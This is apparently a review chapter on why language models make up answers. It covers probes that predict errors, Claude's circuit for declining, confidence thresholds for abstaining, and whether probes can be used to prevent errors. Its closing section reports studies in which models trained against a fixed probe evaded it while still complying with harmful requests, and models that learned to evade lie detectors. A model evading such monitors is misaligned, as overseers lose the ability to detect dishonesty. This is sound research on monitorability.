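This is information about the right answer, which goes beyond recall strength, but the researchers needed the right answer to find it. A layer that gives some support to "Honolulu" does not mark "Chicago" as false, and a probe without the reference answer cannot determine which of the two is correct.

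Errors about obscure subjects are consistent with the signal tracking recall. Probes detect these errors well, and on facts that models remember differently, a model's own hidden states predict its errors slightly better than another model's states do. But a subject's popularity accounts for much of the signal, so recall and question difficulty are hard to tell apart for these errors. The main reason to prefer recall is the small advantage of a model's own states.

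In mathematics, the signal appears to track the difficulty of the question, at least before the model starts to write. Another model's hidden states predict the answering model's errors just as well at that stage, so the signal is unlikely to depend on information that only the answering model has.

Probes do worst on associated and self-consistent errors, the cases that should reveal a representation of falsehood. A pre-answer AUROC of 0.69 could reflect a weak truth signal, but it could also result from the kind of fact requested. Mistral 7B's high-scoring mistake about A. A. Milne's birth year fits the recall interpretation well, since the model has plenty of information about such a famous author.

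## How does a model decide to answer, decline or make something up?

Whether a chat model answers or declines seems to depend on whether its internal estimate of confidence passes a threshold. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model of undisclosed size, features for declining are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. In GPT-4o and three open models of 27 to 671 billion parameters, confidence was a better predictor of which questions a model would decline than the questions' difficulty or wording, but it left much of the behaviour unexplained. A model can therefore make something up because its confidence estimate is too high or its threshold is too low.

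### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku through a more readable copy, in which 30 million features replace the model's MLP neurons. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active on any token, and people can interpret many of them. For a single prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature raises or lowers other features and the output. The copy does not match the original exactly, so a graph only suggests a mechanism, which the researchers tested by changing the same features in the original model.

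One of their questions was about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When the prompt was plain text ending in "plays the sport of", the model completed it with "pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a conversation, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

In the graph for the first word of that apology, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. Features that respond to the conversation format activate this group, so the push towards declining is present whatever the user asks. "Unknown name" features add to that push. The pieces of the name and a general feature for first names activate the "unknown name" features, so these too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

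When the prompt is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The third case is a false answer. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a member of their own team, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson. These features apparently responded to the familiar name even though the model could not recall a paper. Once they had suppressed the tendency to decline, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible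 guess. The Bielik models could likewise recognise an athlete without knowing what he had won.

### Testing the circuit

The interventions mostly gave the results that the graphs predict.

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | It sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
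| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | It still does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" | It makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" | It eventually declines |

The third row counts against the simplest version of the circuit, in which unfamiliarity alone is enough to make the model decline. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by amounts that were large compared with their normal activations, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li raised the same concern about steering with name features in Gemma 2 2B.

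The study does not show how often false answers arise in this way. The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even in these examples the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model computes. The method also copies the attention weights from the original model and treats them as fixed, so it cannot explain why the last prompt token attends more to one name than to another.

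Anthropic has since examined the internals of newer models for other purposes. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a tool that turns an activation into a written explanation. Anthropic used it on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, to look for internal content missing from the model's replies. This analysis did not address how the model chooses between answering and declining, so the circuit remains a finding about a 2024 model.

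### How much confidence a model needs

The circuit includes features that push towards declining, but it does not measure how confident a model must be before it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, estimated this for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek (671 billion parameters) and Qwen (80 billion). They turned 1,000 hard factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and ran up to four phases with each model.

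In phase 1, each model had to choose one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice and then, in a separate prompt, asked how confident it was. In phase 2, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain. In phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma while it answered 500 of those questions. In phase 4, they told each model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated percentage.

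The confidence measure is the phase 1 probability after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The constant, fitted on 1,000 other questions, was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, whose raw probabilities were extremely overconfident. The model could not abstain in phase 1, so the option to abstain cannot have influenced this measure.

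They then modelled each phase 2 decision with a logistic function:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

Difficulty here is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so a higher value means an easier question. Suppose β₀ is 2, β_C is −5 and there is no difficulty term. At a confidence of 0.4, the sum is 2 − 5 × 0.4 = 0, and σ(0) = 0.5, so the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. At a confidence of 0.2, it abstains with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and at 0.8 with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. The threshold is the confidence at which the sum is zero:

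threshold = −β₀ / β_C

The larger β_C is in magnitude, the more abruptly the model switches from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. With β₀ = 20 and β_C = −50, the threshold would still be 0.4, but at a confidence of 0.5 the model would almost never abstain.

For GPT-4o, confidence was the best predictor of abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Even so, all the predictors together reached a pseudo-R² of only 0.14, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction.

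The fitted thresholds were 38% for Gemma and 74% for DeepSeek. The paper reports 77% for GPT-4o, but its coefficients for confidence alone (2.746 and −4.871) give 56%.

The models' answers show how well they chose which questions to decline. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the other figures. The estimate for declined questions assumes that a model would have picked the same option in both phases.

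| Model | Right in phase 1 | Phase 2: right / wrong / abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Estimated accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0 / 13.4 / 56.6% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6 / 31.2 / 27.2% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8 / 4.2 / 82.0% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1 / 16.1 / 43.8% | 71% | 59% |

Confidence influenced whether the models declined, but they still declined many questions they would probably have got right. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave up about 34 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. Its phase 1 confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so declining the questions with the lowest confidence would have avoided far more errors for the same number of abstentions.

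Some of the models' caution came from the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The thresholds were measured under that warning and may be quite different in ordinary conversation. Multiple choice also allows a model to answer by elimination. For example, one question asked who had received an engineering award, and the options included "Golden Gate", which is not a person.

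The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of the phase 2 questions. This was reasonable, since there was little abstention to fit a curve to. The finding that confidence guides abstention in every model analysed therefore leaves out the one model that hardly abstained, where a decision that ignores confidence would be most likely to appear.

### Steering confidence

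To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B at the last prompt token. They used 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its best option to abstaining and 25 where the preference was slight. The model had answered all 50 correctly. The steering direction was the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, scaled to between 1.5% and 6% of the hidden state's length. This was much weaker steering than in the original name-recognition experiments.

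Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes.

The steering may have moved confidence from the abstention option to the real options, or changed the rule that turns a given level of confidence into a decision. The researchers estimated the contribution of each with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the parts that pass through each measured step. The shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the total effect and the change of rule for 26%. The results were similar when they controlled for the difficulty of the question. A further direct effect remained, and the parts do not add up to 100% because the model is not linear.

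The steering effect is strong evidence that this direction influences whether Gemma abstains, but the evidence that it represents confidence is weaker. The researchers built the direction from the gap between the best option and the abstention option, so it may just encode readiness to answer. Their measure of shifted confidence has a similar problem. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than all the others. Measuring how far probability moved away from that option is close to measuring abstention itself, and would account for much of the effect whatever the direction represented.

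The accuracy figures are also consistent with the direction representing a general readiness to answer. At its most cautious, the steered model answered only a third of the questions and got 59% of those right, compared with 55% when it had to answer every question in phase 1. Steering greatly changed how many questions Gemma answered but did little to make it choose the ones it knew. A direction computed from phase 1, where the model could not abstain, would better separate confidence from readiness to answer.

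### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4, the instructed threshold T ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to abstaining when T reached its own confidence. At a confidence of 80%, the estimated switching point was 76% for DeepSeek, about 54% for Gemma and about 46% for GPT-4o. If told to answer only when its confidence was above 60%, GPT-4o would still abstain on about three in five questions where its confidence was 80%.

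Abstention rose with T in all four models, and adding phase 1 confidence to the statistical model improved its predictions for each. Pseudo-R² rose from 0.11 to 0.24 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.34 to 0.37 for Gemma. Gemma also needed a different prompt, because with the one written for GPT-4o it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one under which Gemma abstained on every question at T = 100%. A model's apparent threshold can therefore depend heavily on how the instruction is worded.

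### What stated confidence adds

The models' stated confidence was worse than their calibrated probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, each measure helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other and for question difficulty. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The decision to abstain therefore seems to draw on more than the probabilities of the answer options. This fits the later finding that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to stand by its answer more closely than it tracks correctness.

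Kumaran and colleagues looked for a common source of the two confidence measures in Gemma's hidden state at the last token before the answer, the colon after "Answer". In phase 1, linear probes on this state at layer 37 explained 58% of the variation in calibrated probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Given the hidden state, neither measure added useful information about the other. The researchers conclude that both measures capture only part of one richer internal state.

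Some of this is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the last-layer state of that token. The result for stated confidence is more informative, because the model gives that rating in a separate prompt after it has answered. On open trivia questions, most of the information behind Gemma's ratings appeared only after the answer. With multiple choice, the model has read the possible answers by the time it reaches the colon, so it can evaluate them earlier. A control supports this, since probes at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost none of the variation in either measure.

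A probe on Gemma's hidden state predicted whether its answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for calibrated probability. The paper gives 0.81 for Gemma's calibrated probability elsewhere, apparently on the separate calibration questions, and does not explain the gap. Any further information about correctness in the hidden state also did not help predict which questions Gemma declined. Whether Gemma abstained depended on its confidence, even when that confidence was misplaced.

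### Why training may favour guessing

A model's threshold for answering depends partly on its training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training first produces a model that will make errors and then rewards it for guessing.

The argument about the first stage concerns base models, which learn to reproduce the distribution of their training text. Kalai and colleagues use such a model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove a lower bound on how often the model will generate errors:

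error rate ≥ 2 · misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after this stage. A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 20% of the mix and δ is close to zero, its error rate is at least 0.40 − 2/364, or about 39%.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in its training data. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in that data estimates the share that never appear. If 20% appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid false answers by always replying "I don't know", but it would then reproduce its training text very badly, which pretraining penalises.

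The argument about the second stage is that grading favors guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If p is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. For example, if a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and declines the rest, it scores 60. If another model can answer the same 60 but guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 right, it scores 64, despite giving 36 false answers. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

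They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays off when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, that is, when p > t

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3 points, although the paper prints 2. With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses would score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, and the one that declines would still score 60. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0.

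*Why Language Models Hallucinate* supports the argument with proofs and a survey of benchmarks. It does not compare models trained under different grading rules, so the size of the effect is unknown. Grading is only one possible influence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, which would also reward guessing.

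Current models fit the argument only in part. Llama 3.1 70B almost never abstained, as the argument predicts. But Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, and Anthropic had trained it to avoid making things up, so training can also make a model more likely to decline. Abstention also depends heavily on the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. In phase 2, a model from the same family abstained 82% of the time under a prompt that warned of questions without a correct answer.

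Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 show the effect of moving the threshold. The model answered factual questions on 41 topics without web access, and its net score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly below that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the two models know about the same amount, the extra answers were right roughly half the time. The newer model would score higher on a test that counts only right answers and lower on one that penalises errors heavily. The system card does not explain why it abstains less.

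### Three sources of a false answer

The threshold model helps separate three ways a language model can come to make something up. One is a missing signal, where nothing in the model's state before it answers distinguishes the coming error from a right answer, as with a slip halfway through a long calculation. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on every question and is right on 70% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its right answers. If the threshold is well below 0.7, the model answers nearly everything and is wrong 30% of the time. If it is well above 0.7, the model declines nearly everything.

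The signal itself can also be wrong, so that the model is highly confident in a false answer. LLaMA-3-8B's false answers built on a strong association are the clearest examples, and training the model to decline did little to stop them. Raising the confidence threshold for answering would not help much either, because it would first block correct answers given with slightly lower confidence.

A model can also give false answers when its confidence is accurate but its threshold for answering is too low. Suppose a model is right on 30% of a group of questions and has a confidence of 0.3 on each. With the coefficients from the worked example (2 and −5), it abstains on 62% of them. If training lowers β₀ to 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the model abstains on only 27%. Its confidence is as accurate as before, but it now answers most of these questions, and most of those answers are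 false. The Bielik models come close to this. They almost never declined questions about athletes, although their hidden states indicated which names were unfamiliar. The effect is much the same if β_C is close to zero, because the model then abstains at a fixed rate whatever its confidence.

All three sources produce a fluent false answer, so telling them apart requires reading the model's state. A low probe score before a false answer points to the threshold, and a high score points to a wrong signal. If the probe finds no difference between errors and right answers, that suggests a missing signal, but the information may be in another layer or in a form the probe cannot read. A low score is also ambiguous, because the probe may have found something the model does not use when it decides whether to answer.

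Some cases fit more than one description. Claude's "known answer" features were active for Karpathy even though the model could not name one of his papers, which looks like a wrong signal. But the features were less active than for Jordan, and the model declined once the researchers suppressed them enough. A circuit that required stronger activation before the model answered might have avoided the error with the same signal.

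## Can the signal be used to prevent errors?

A system can use the signal to decline the questions it is most likely to get wrong, or to look up their answers, so that fewer false answers reach the user. Changing the model's activations to correct wrong answers, known as steering, has worked much less well. In the most direct test, on seven open models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, steering corrected none of the errors. Training with probe scores has reduced false claims and dishonest answers in models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, but a model can learn to evade a probe that stays fixed during training.

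### Declining the lowest-scored questions

Suppose a model would answer 640 of 1,000 questions correctly. A probe scores every question before the model answers, and the system declines the 300 with the lowest scores. Of those 300, the model would have got 180 wrong.

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 640 | 360 | 64% |
| The 300 declined | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| The 700 answered | 520 | 180 | 74% |

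Declining halves the number of false answers, removing 180, but also loses 120 right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, declining changes the total score by 180c − 120, so it raises the score when c is above 2/3. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, declining would lower the score by 120 points.

This example does not require an unusually good probe. The probe flags half of the errors and 19% of the right answers. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73, the lowest that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on trivia.

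*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with output probability as predictors of a model's errors. Seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families each answered 500 trivia questions. The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token and at each of the next four positions. Output probability predicted errors better than the probes did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.752, against 0.671 for the best probe. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROCs were 0.761 and 0.660, a gap of 0.101, although the abstract gives the gap as 0.157.

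At the last prompt token, the Qwen probe reached only 0.630. Under the same assumption about the scores, that probe would raise accuracy in the example from 64% to about 69%, while output probability would raise it to about 75%. But each probe was trained on only about 400 questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on thousands and reached 0.76 on trivia with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

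Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's advantage is timing, because output probability is available only once the model has started to answer. They also report that the signal is strongest at the last prompt token in some larger models. AUROC fell by 0.083 in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.012) and by 0.029 in Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.038) between that token and the fourth position after it. With seven models, some low p-values could occur by chance, and they say only the Pythia result remains significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. But that correction requires the smallest of the seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so the Pythia result isn't significant either. An early warning can still be useful even if it isn't the strongest one, for example when a system must decide whether to search before the model writes anything.

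### Steering cannot supply a missing fact

Roy and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction could correct the errors. They took the difference v between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers and added it at the last prompt token, in the layer where the probe worked best:

h(new) = h + α·v

The steering experiment used six values of α, from −3 to +3 standard deviations of the activations, in each of the seven models. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations. Steering the last layer instead gave the same result.

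A correction rate of exactly zero is surprising, because almost any disturbance of a model turns a few wrong answers into right ones, as steering did in the small arithmetic model of Nwadike and colleagues. The rate also stayed at zero when the models sampled their answers at random, although sampling alone should correct some errors. The steering may have left most answers unchanged, or disrupted them so much that they failed the exact-match marking. Roy and colleagues do not report how many answers changed or how many right answers became wrong. Their result is good evidence that this form of steering doesn't work, but weaker evidence that other forms wouldn't.

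Adding the vector v probably won't do much to correct answers, because v is the same for every question. If a model's weights do not contain the birth years of two obscure players, adding v for both questions cannot supply the two different years. But one direction can be enough to make a model decline, because the same response can work for every question. The failure to correct answers is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that steering makes Gemma 2 2B decline.

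Steering is more likely to work when the model has already learned the right answer but favours a wrong one. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that shifts activations towards truthful answers, improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model may have learned both the misconception and the truth, so a general shift towards truthful answers could change which one it writes. For most trivia questions, the shift would have to favour a specific word, and Ruscio and Thompson needed the right answer to identify that word.

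The direction that detects a problem may also differ from the one that controls it. Galeone and colleagues found that the two were nearly perpendicular in their experiments on Gemma 2 2B. They contrast this with refusals in Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, where a single direction both detects and controls the behavior.

The same limit appears outside question answering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting across five categories of behaviour. Steering matched or beat prompting at eliciting personality traits, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them. Steering also lowered the coherence of the text from about 88 to 49.

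### Looking up the answer

A search can supply a fact the model lacks, which a vector cannot do. An early system, *Probing-RAG* (2024), used small classifiers on the hidden states of Gemma 2B, from the sixth of its 18 layers upwards, to decide whether the model needed another search. A question flagged as likely to produce an error can also go to a stronger model, as in the routing experiments on mathematics.

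Searching for every question can lower accuracy. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 methods of deciding when to search, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Accuracy on trivia fell from 63.6% without searching to 61.0% with one search per question, probably because irrelevant passages misled the model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, searching raised accuracy from 28.6% to 41.0%.

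The best trigger for trivia used the model's output uncertainty. It reached 66.2% with an average of 0.28 searches per question, although the researchers picked it after seeing the results. On the other five collections, the best such trigger beat always searching by at most 1.6 percentage points.

One of the 35 methods, SeaKR, uses the model's internal states to decide when to search. It was good at identifying which single-fact questions the model couldn't answer, but worse on questions that combine facts. Good detection did not guarantee good answers. On questions from Google searches, SeaKR answered 40.6% correctly, below the 44.6% the model achieved with no search, and it ran the model 14.6 times per question. SeaKR also chooses which retrieved passage the model sees, so the lower accuracy may come from that step rather than from the decision to search.

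A probe at the last prompt token needs much less computation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained one for each of six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The tools included search engines, calculators and code runners. The researchers had the model answer each of 900 training tasks without tools and labelled the task "tool needed" if the model failed. The label therefore records whether the model can succeed alone, much like the labels for an ordinary correctness probe.

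On 2,250 new tasks, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. The system then began the model's reply with one of two sentences, saying either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and let the model continue. On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with a drop from 79.5% to 69.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and a rise from 83.1% to about 88% in Llama 3.3 70B.

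Using the probe also led to higher accuracy than using the model's own reports. Sun and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 4B by letting different signals choose between the same two opening sentences. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the probability that the model would answer "no" when asked whether it could manage without tools. With fewer calls, accuracy was 84.8% with the probe at 0.46 calls per task and 82.4% with the model's stated confidence at 0.52.

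The high AUROCs partly reflect the test's design, which mixes tasks that most models can solve, such as small sums, with tasks that are nearly impossible without tools, such as questions about invented people. When the researchers trained a probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, it did somewhat worse than the original probe at most comparable settings, which suggests that the original detects more than difficulty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out the original probe relying on other surface cues.

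The results were weaker on ordinary question collections. Probes trained on 250 questions from each large collection had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84. The table shows Qwen3 4B's accuracy and total searches on 250 test questions from each collection, using the threshold that worked best on those same questions.

| Collection | Normal behaviour | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 69.6%, 344 searches | 69.2%, 275 searches |
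| Google questions (NQ) | 44.8%, 263 searches | 42.0%, 248 searches |
| HotpotQA | 26.0%, 802 searches | 28.8%, 404 searches |
| MuSiQue (three or four facts) | 19.6%, 829 searches | 20.4%, 431 searches |

On HotpotQA, a prompt that required the model to search also cut the number of searches, to 367, and kept accuracy at 26.0%. On MuSiQue, the same prompt cut searches to 362 with 20.4% accuracy, a better result than the probe's. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from preventing repeated searches on one question, and less from recognising which questions need a search.

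Researchers can also train the model itself to choose whether to search or answer. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes one of two special tokens to indicate its choice. The model's hidden states at the last prompt token form separate clusters for the two choices. That is expected, because the model computes the choice from that state, so the clusters do not show whether the choice is good.

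### Making the model think again

In reasoning tasks, a system could respond to a warning by having the model reconsider. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tested this in *What Am I Missing?* on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters and an Olmo model with 7 billion. They paused the model partway through a solution and had it write a question about its own work. The model then rewrote the step, usually after answering the question itself.

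Before anyone had answered the question, a small network used the hidden states from just before and just after it to predict the share of continuations that would end correctly. Its Brier score ranged from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.121 for the largest. Using both states worked better than using either alone, so writing the question seems to reveal something about the likely outcome.

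The gating rule sampled several questions and triggered an intervention if the lowest predicted success rate was 0.6 or less. The more selective version first used another model to grade reasoning steps and pick out the weak ones. This version intervened in 539 attempts, 277 of them on problems the model usually got wrong and 262 on problems it usually got right.

Among the problems it usually got wrong, the share of right answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Among the ones it usually got right, it fell by 7.4. The net effect depends on the mix:

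gain = w·a − (1 − w)·b

where w is the share of flagged cases that would have gone wrong, a is the average improvement on those, and b is the average damage to the rest. Here w was 0.514 and a and b were about equal, so the gain was 0.2 points. When the probe alone decided at regular intervals, only 30% of the interventions fell on problems that the model usually got wrong, and accuracy on the flagged attempts dropped by 1.3 points.

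Accuracy fell most, by 13.8 points, on questions the model had answered correctly in all five baseline attempts. Luo and colleagues suggest that the intervention implies doubt, which leads the model to abandon a good solution. A better detector would raise w, but the correction would also have to leave right answers unchanged. In the declining example, where the model would get 60% of the 300 flagged questions wrong, a correction with these effects would produce a net gain of only about four right answers.

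### Training with probe scores

A probe can also influence what a model learns. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) uses one to predict whether a model will fill in the parameters of a tool call correctly. The probe's scores help select training examples and choose among sampled values. In its own domain, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.914 for token probability, and it still reached 0.982 on the model's next training checkpoint. It got worse with a different dataset, model or sampling temperature. Selecting examples puts little pressure on the model to change in ways that mislead the probe, which may be why the probe still worked at the next checkpoint.

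Using the score as a reward is riskier, because training then favours whatever raises the score. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma 3 12B, on long factual replies like those that Obeso and colleagues studied. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's replies. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. Those scores formed part of the reward for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce highly rewarded outputs more often.

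The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from the repairs themselves, and 35 from inserting the repairs into the reply as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the reply more accurate. The same monitoring and inserted repairs reduced the untrained model's false claims by about 31%. The monitor caught only 56% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so an error in its judgement could affect both.

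The trained model did not evade the probes. It made about as many claims per reply as before (63.4 against 63.6), and the reward probes worked equally well on its own hidden states. This is probably because the probes scored its text by reading the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so changing its own hidden states could not raise its reward unless the text changed too. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training might still lead to evasion.

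*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows what can happen without that protection. It applies the probe to the activations of the model in training and penalises each token by

penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and a positive z marks the unwanted property, such as harmfulness or dishonesty. The penalty disappears once z falls to −1. When the researchers trained models to be less harmful against a fixed probe, the penalty dropped to zero but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. They had moved their activations across the probe's boundary without changing their behaviour enough.

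Refitting the probe after every training step fixed much of this. Each refit used the current model's activations for the same labelled texts, so a shift in activations no longer hid the unwanted property. Qwen3-14B's honesty score on 100 test prompts rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several, with no loss on general tests. The score measures whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs when the prompt pressures it to.

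After training the models against a probe, the researchers trained new linear probes on them from scratch. The new probes still separated honest from dishonest texts with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before this training, so training against a probe does not necessarily destroy the signal. But the test texts came from the same collection as the probes' training data, so these figures alone do not show that a probe would catch the dishonest answers the trained model still gives.

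*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews earlier results, which also depend on the set-up. In one study, models trained with lie detectors learned either to be honest or to evade the detectors, depending on the conditions. In another, models trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade standard linear probes but not probes that combine information from many tokens.

Dishonesty is also easier to train away than ignorance. A model can learn to stop contradicting its own beliefs, but penalising its hidden state won't teach it a birth year it never learned. Training against a probe that predicts errors might teach the model to decline to answer, if declining earns a good score. It might also teach the model to represent unfamiliar names as familiar ones, so that it still gives false answers but the probe no longer detects them.
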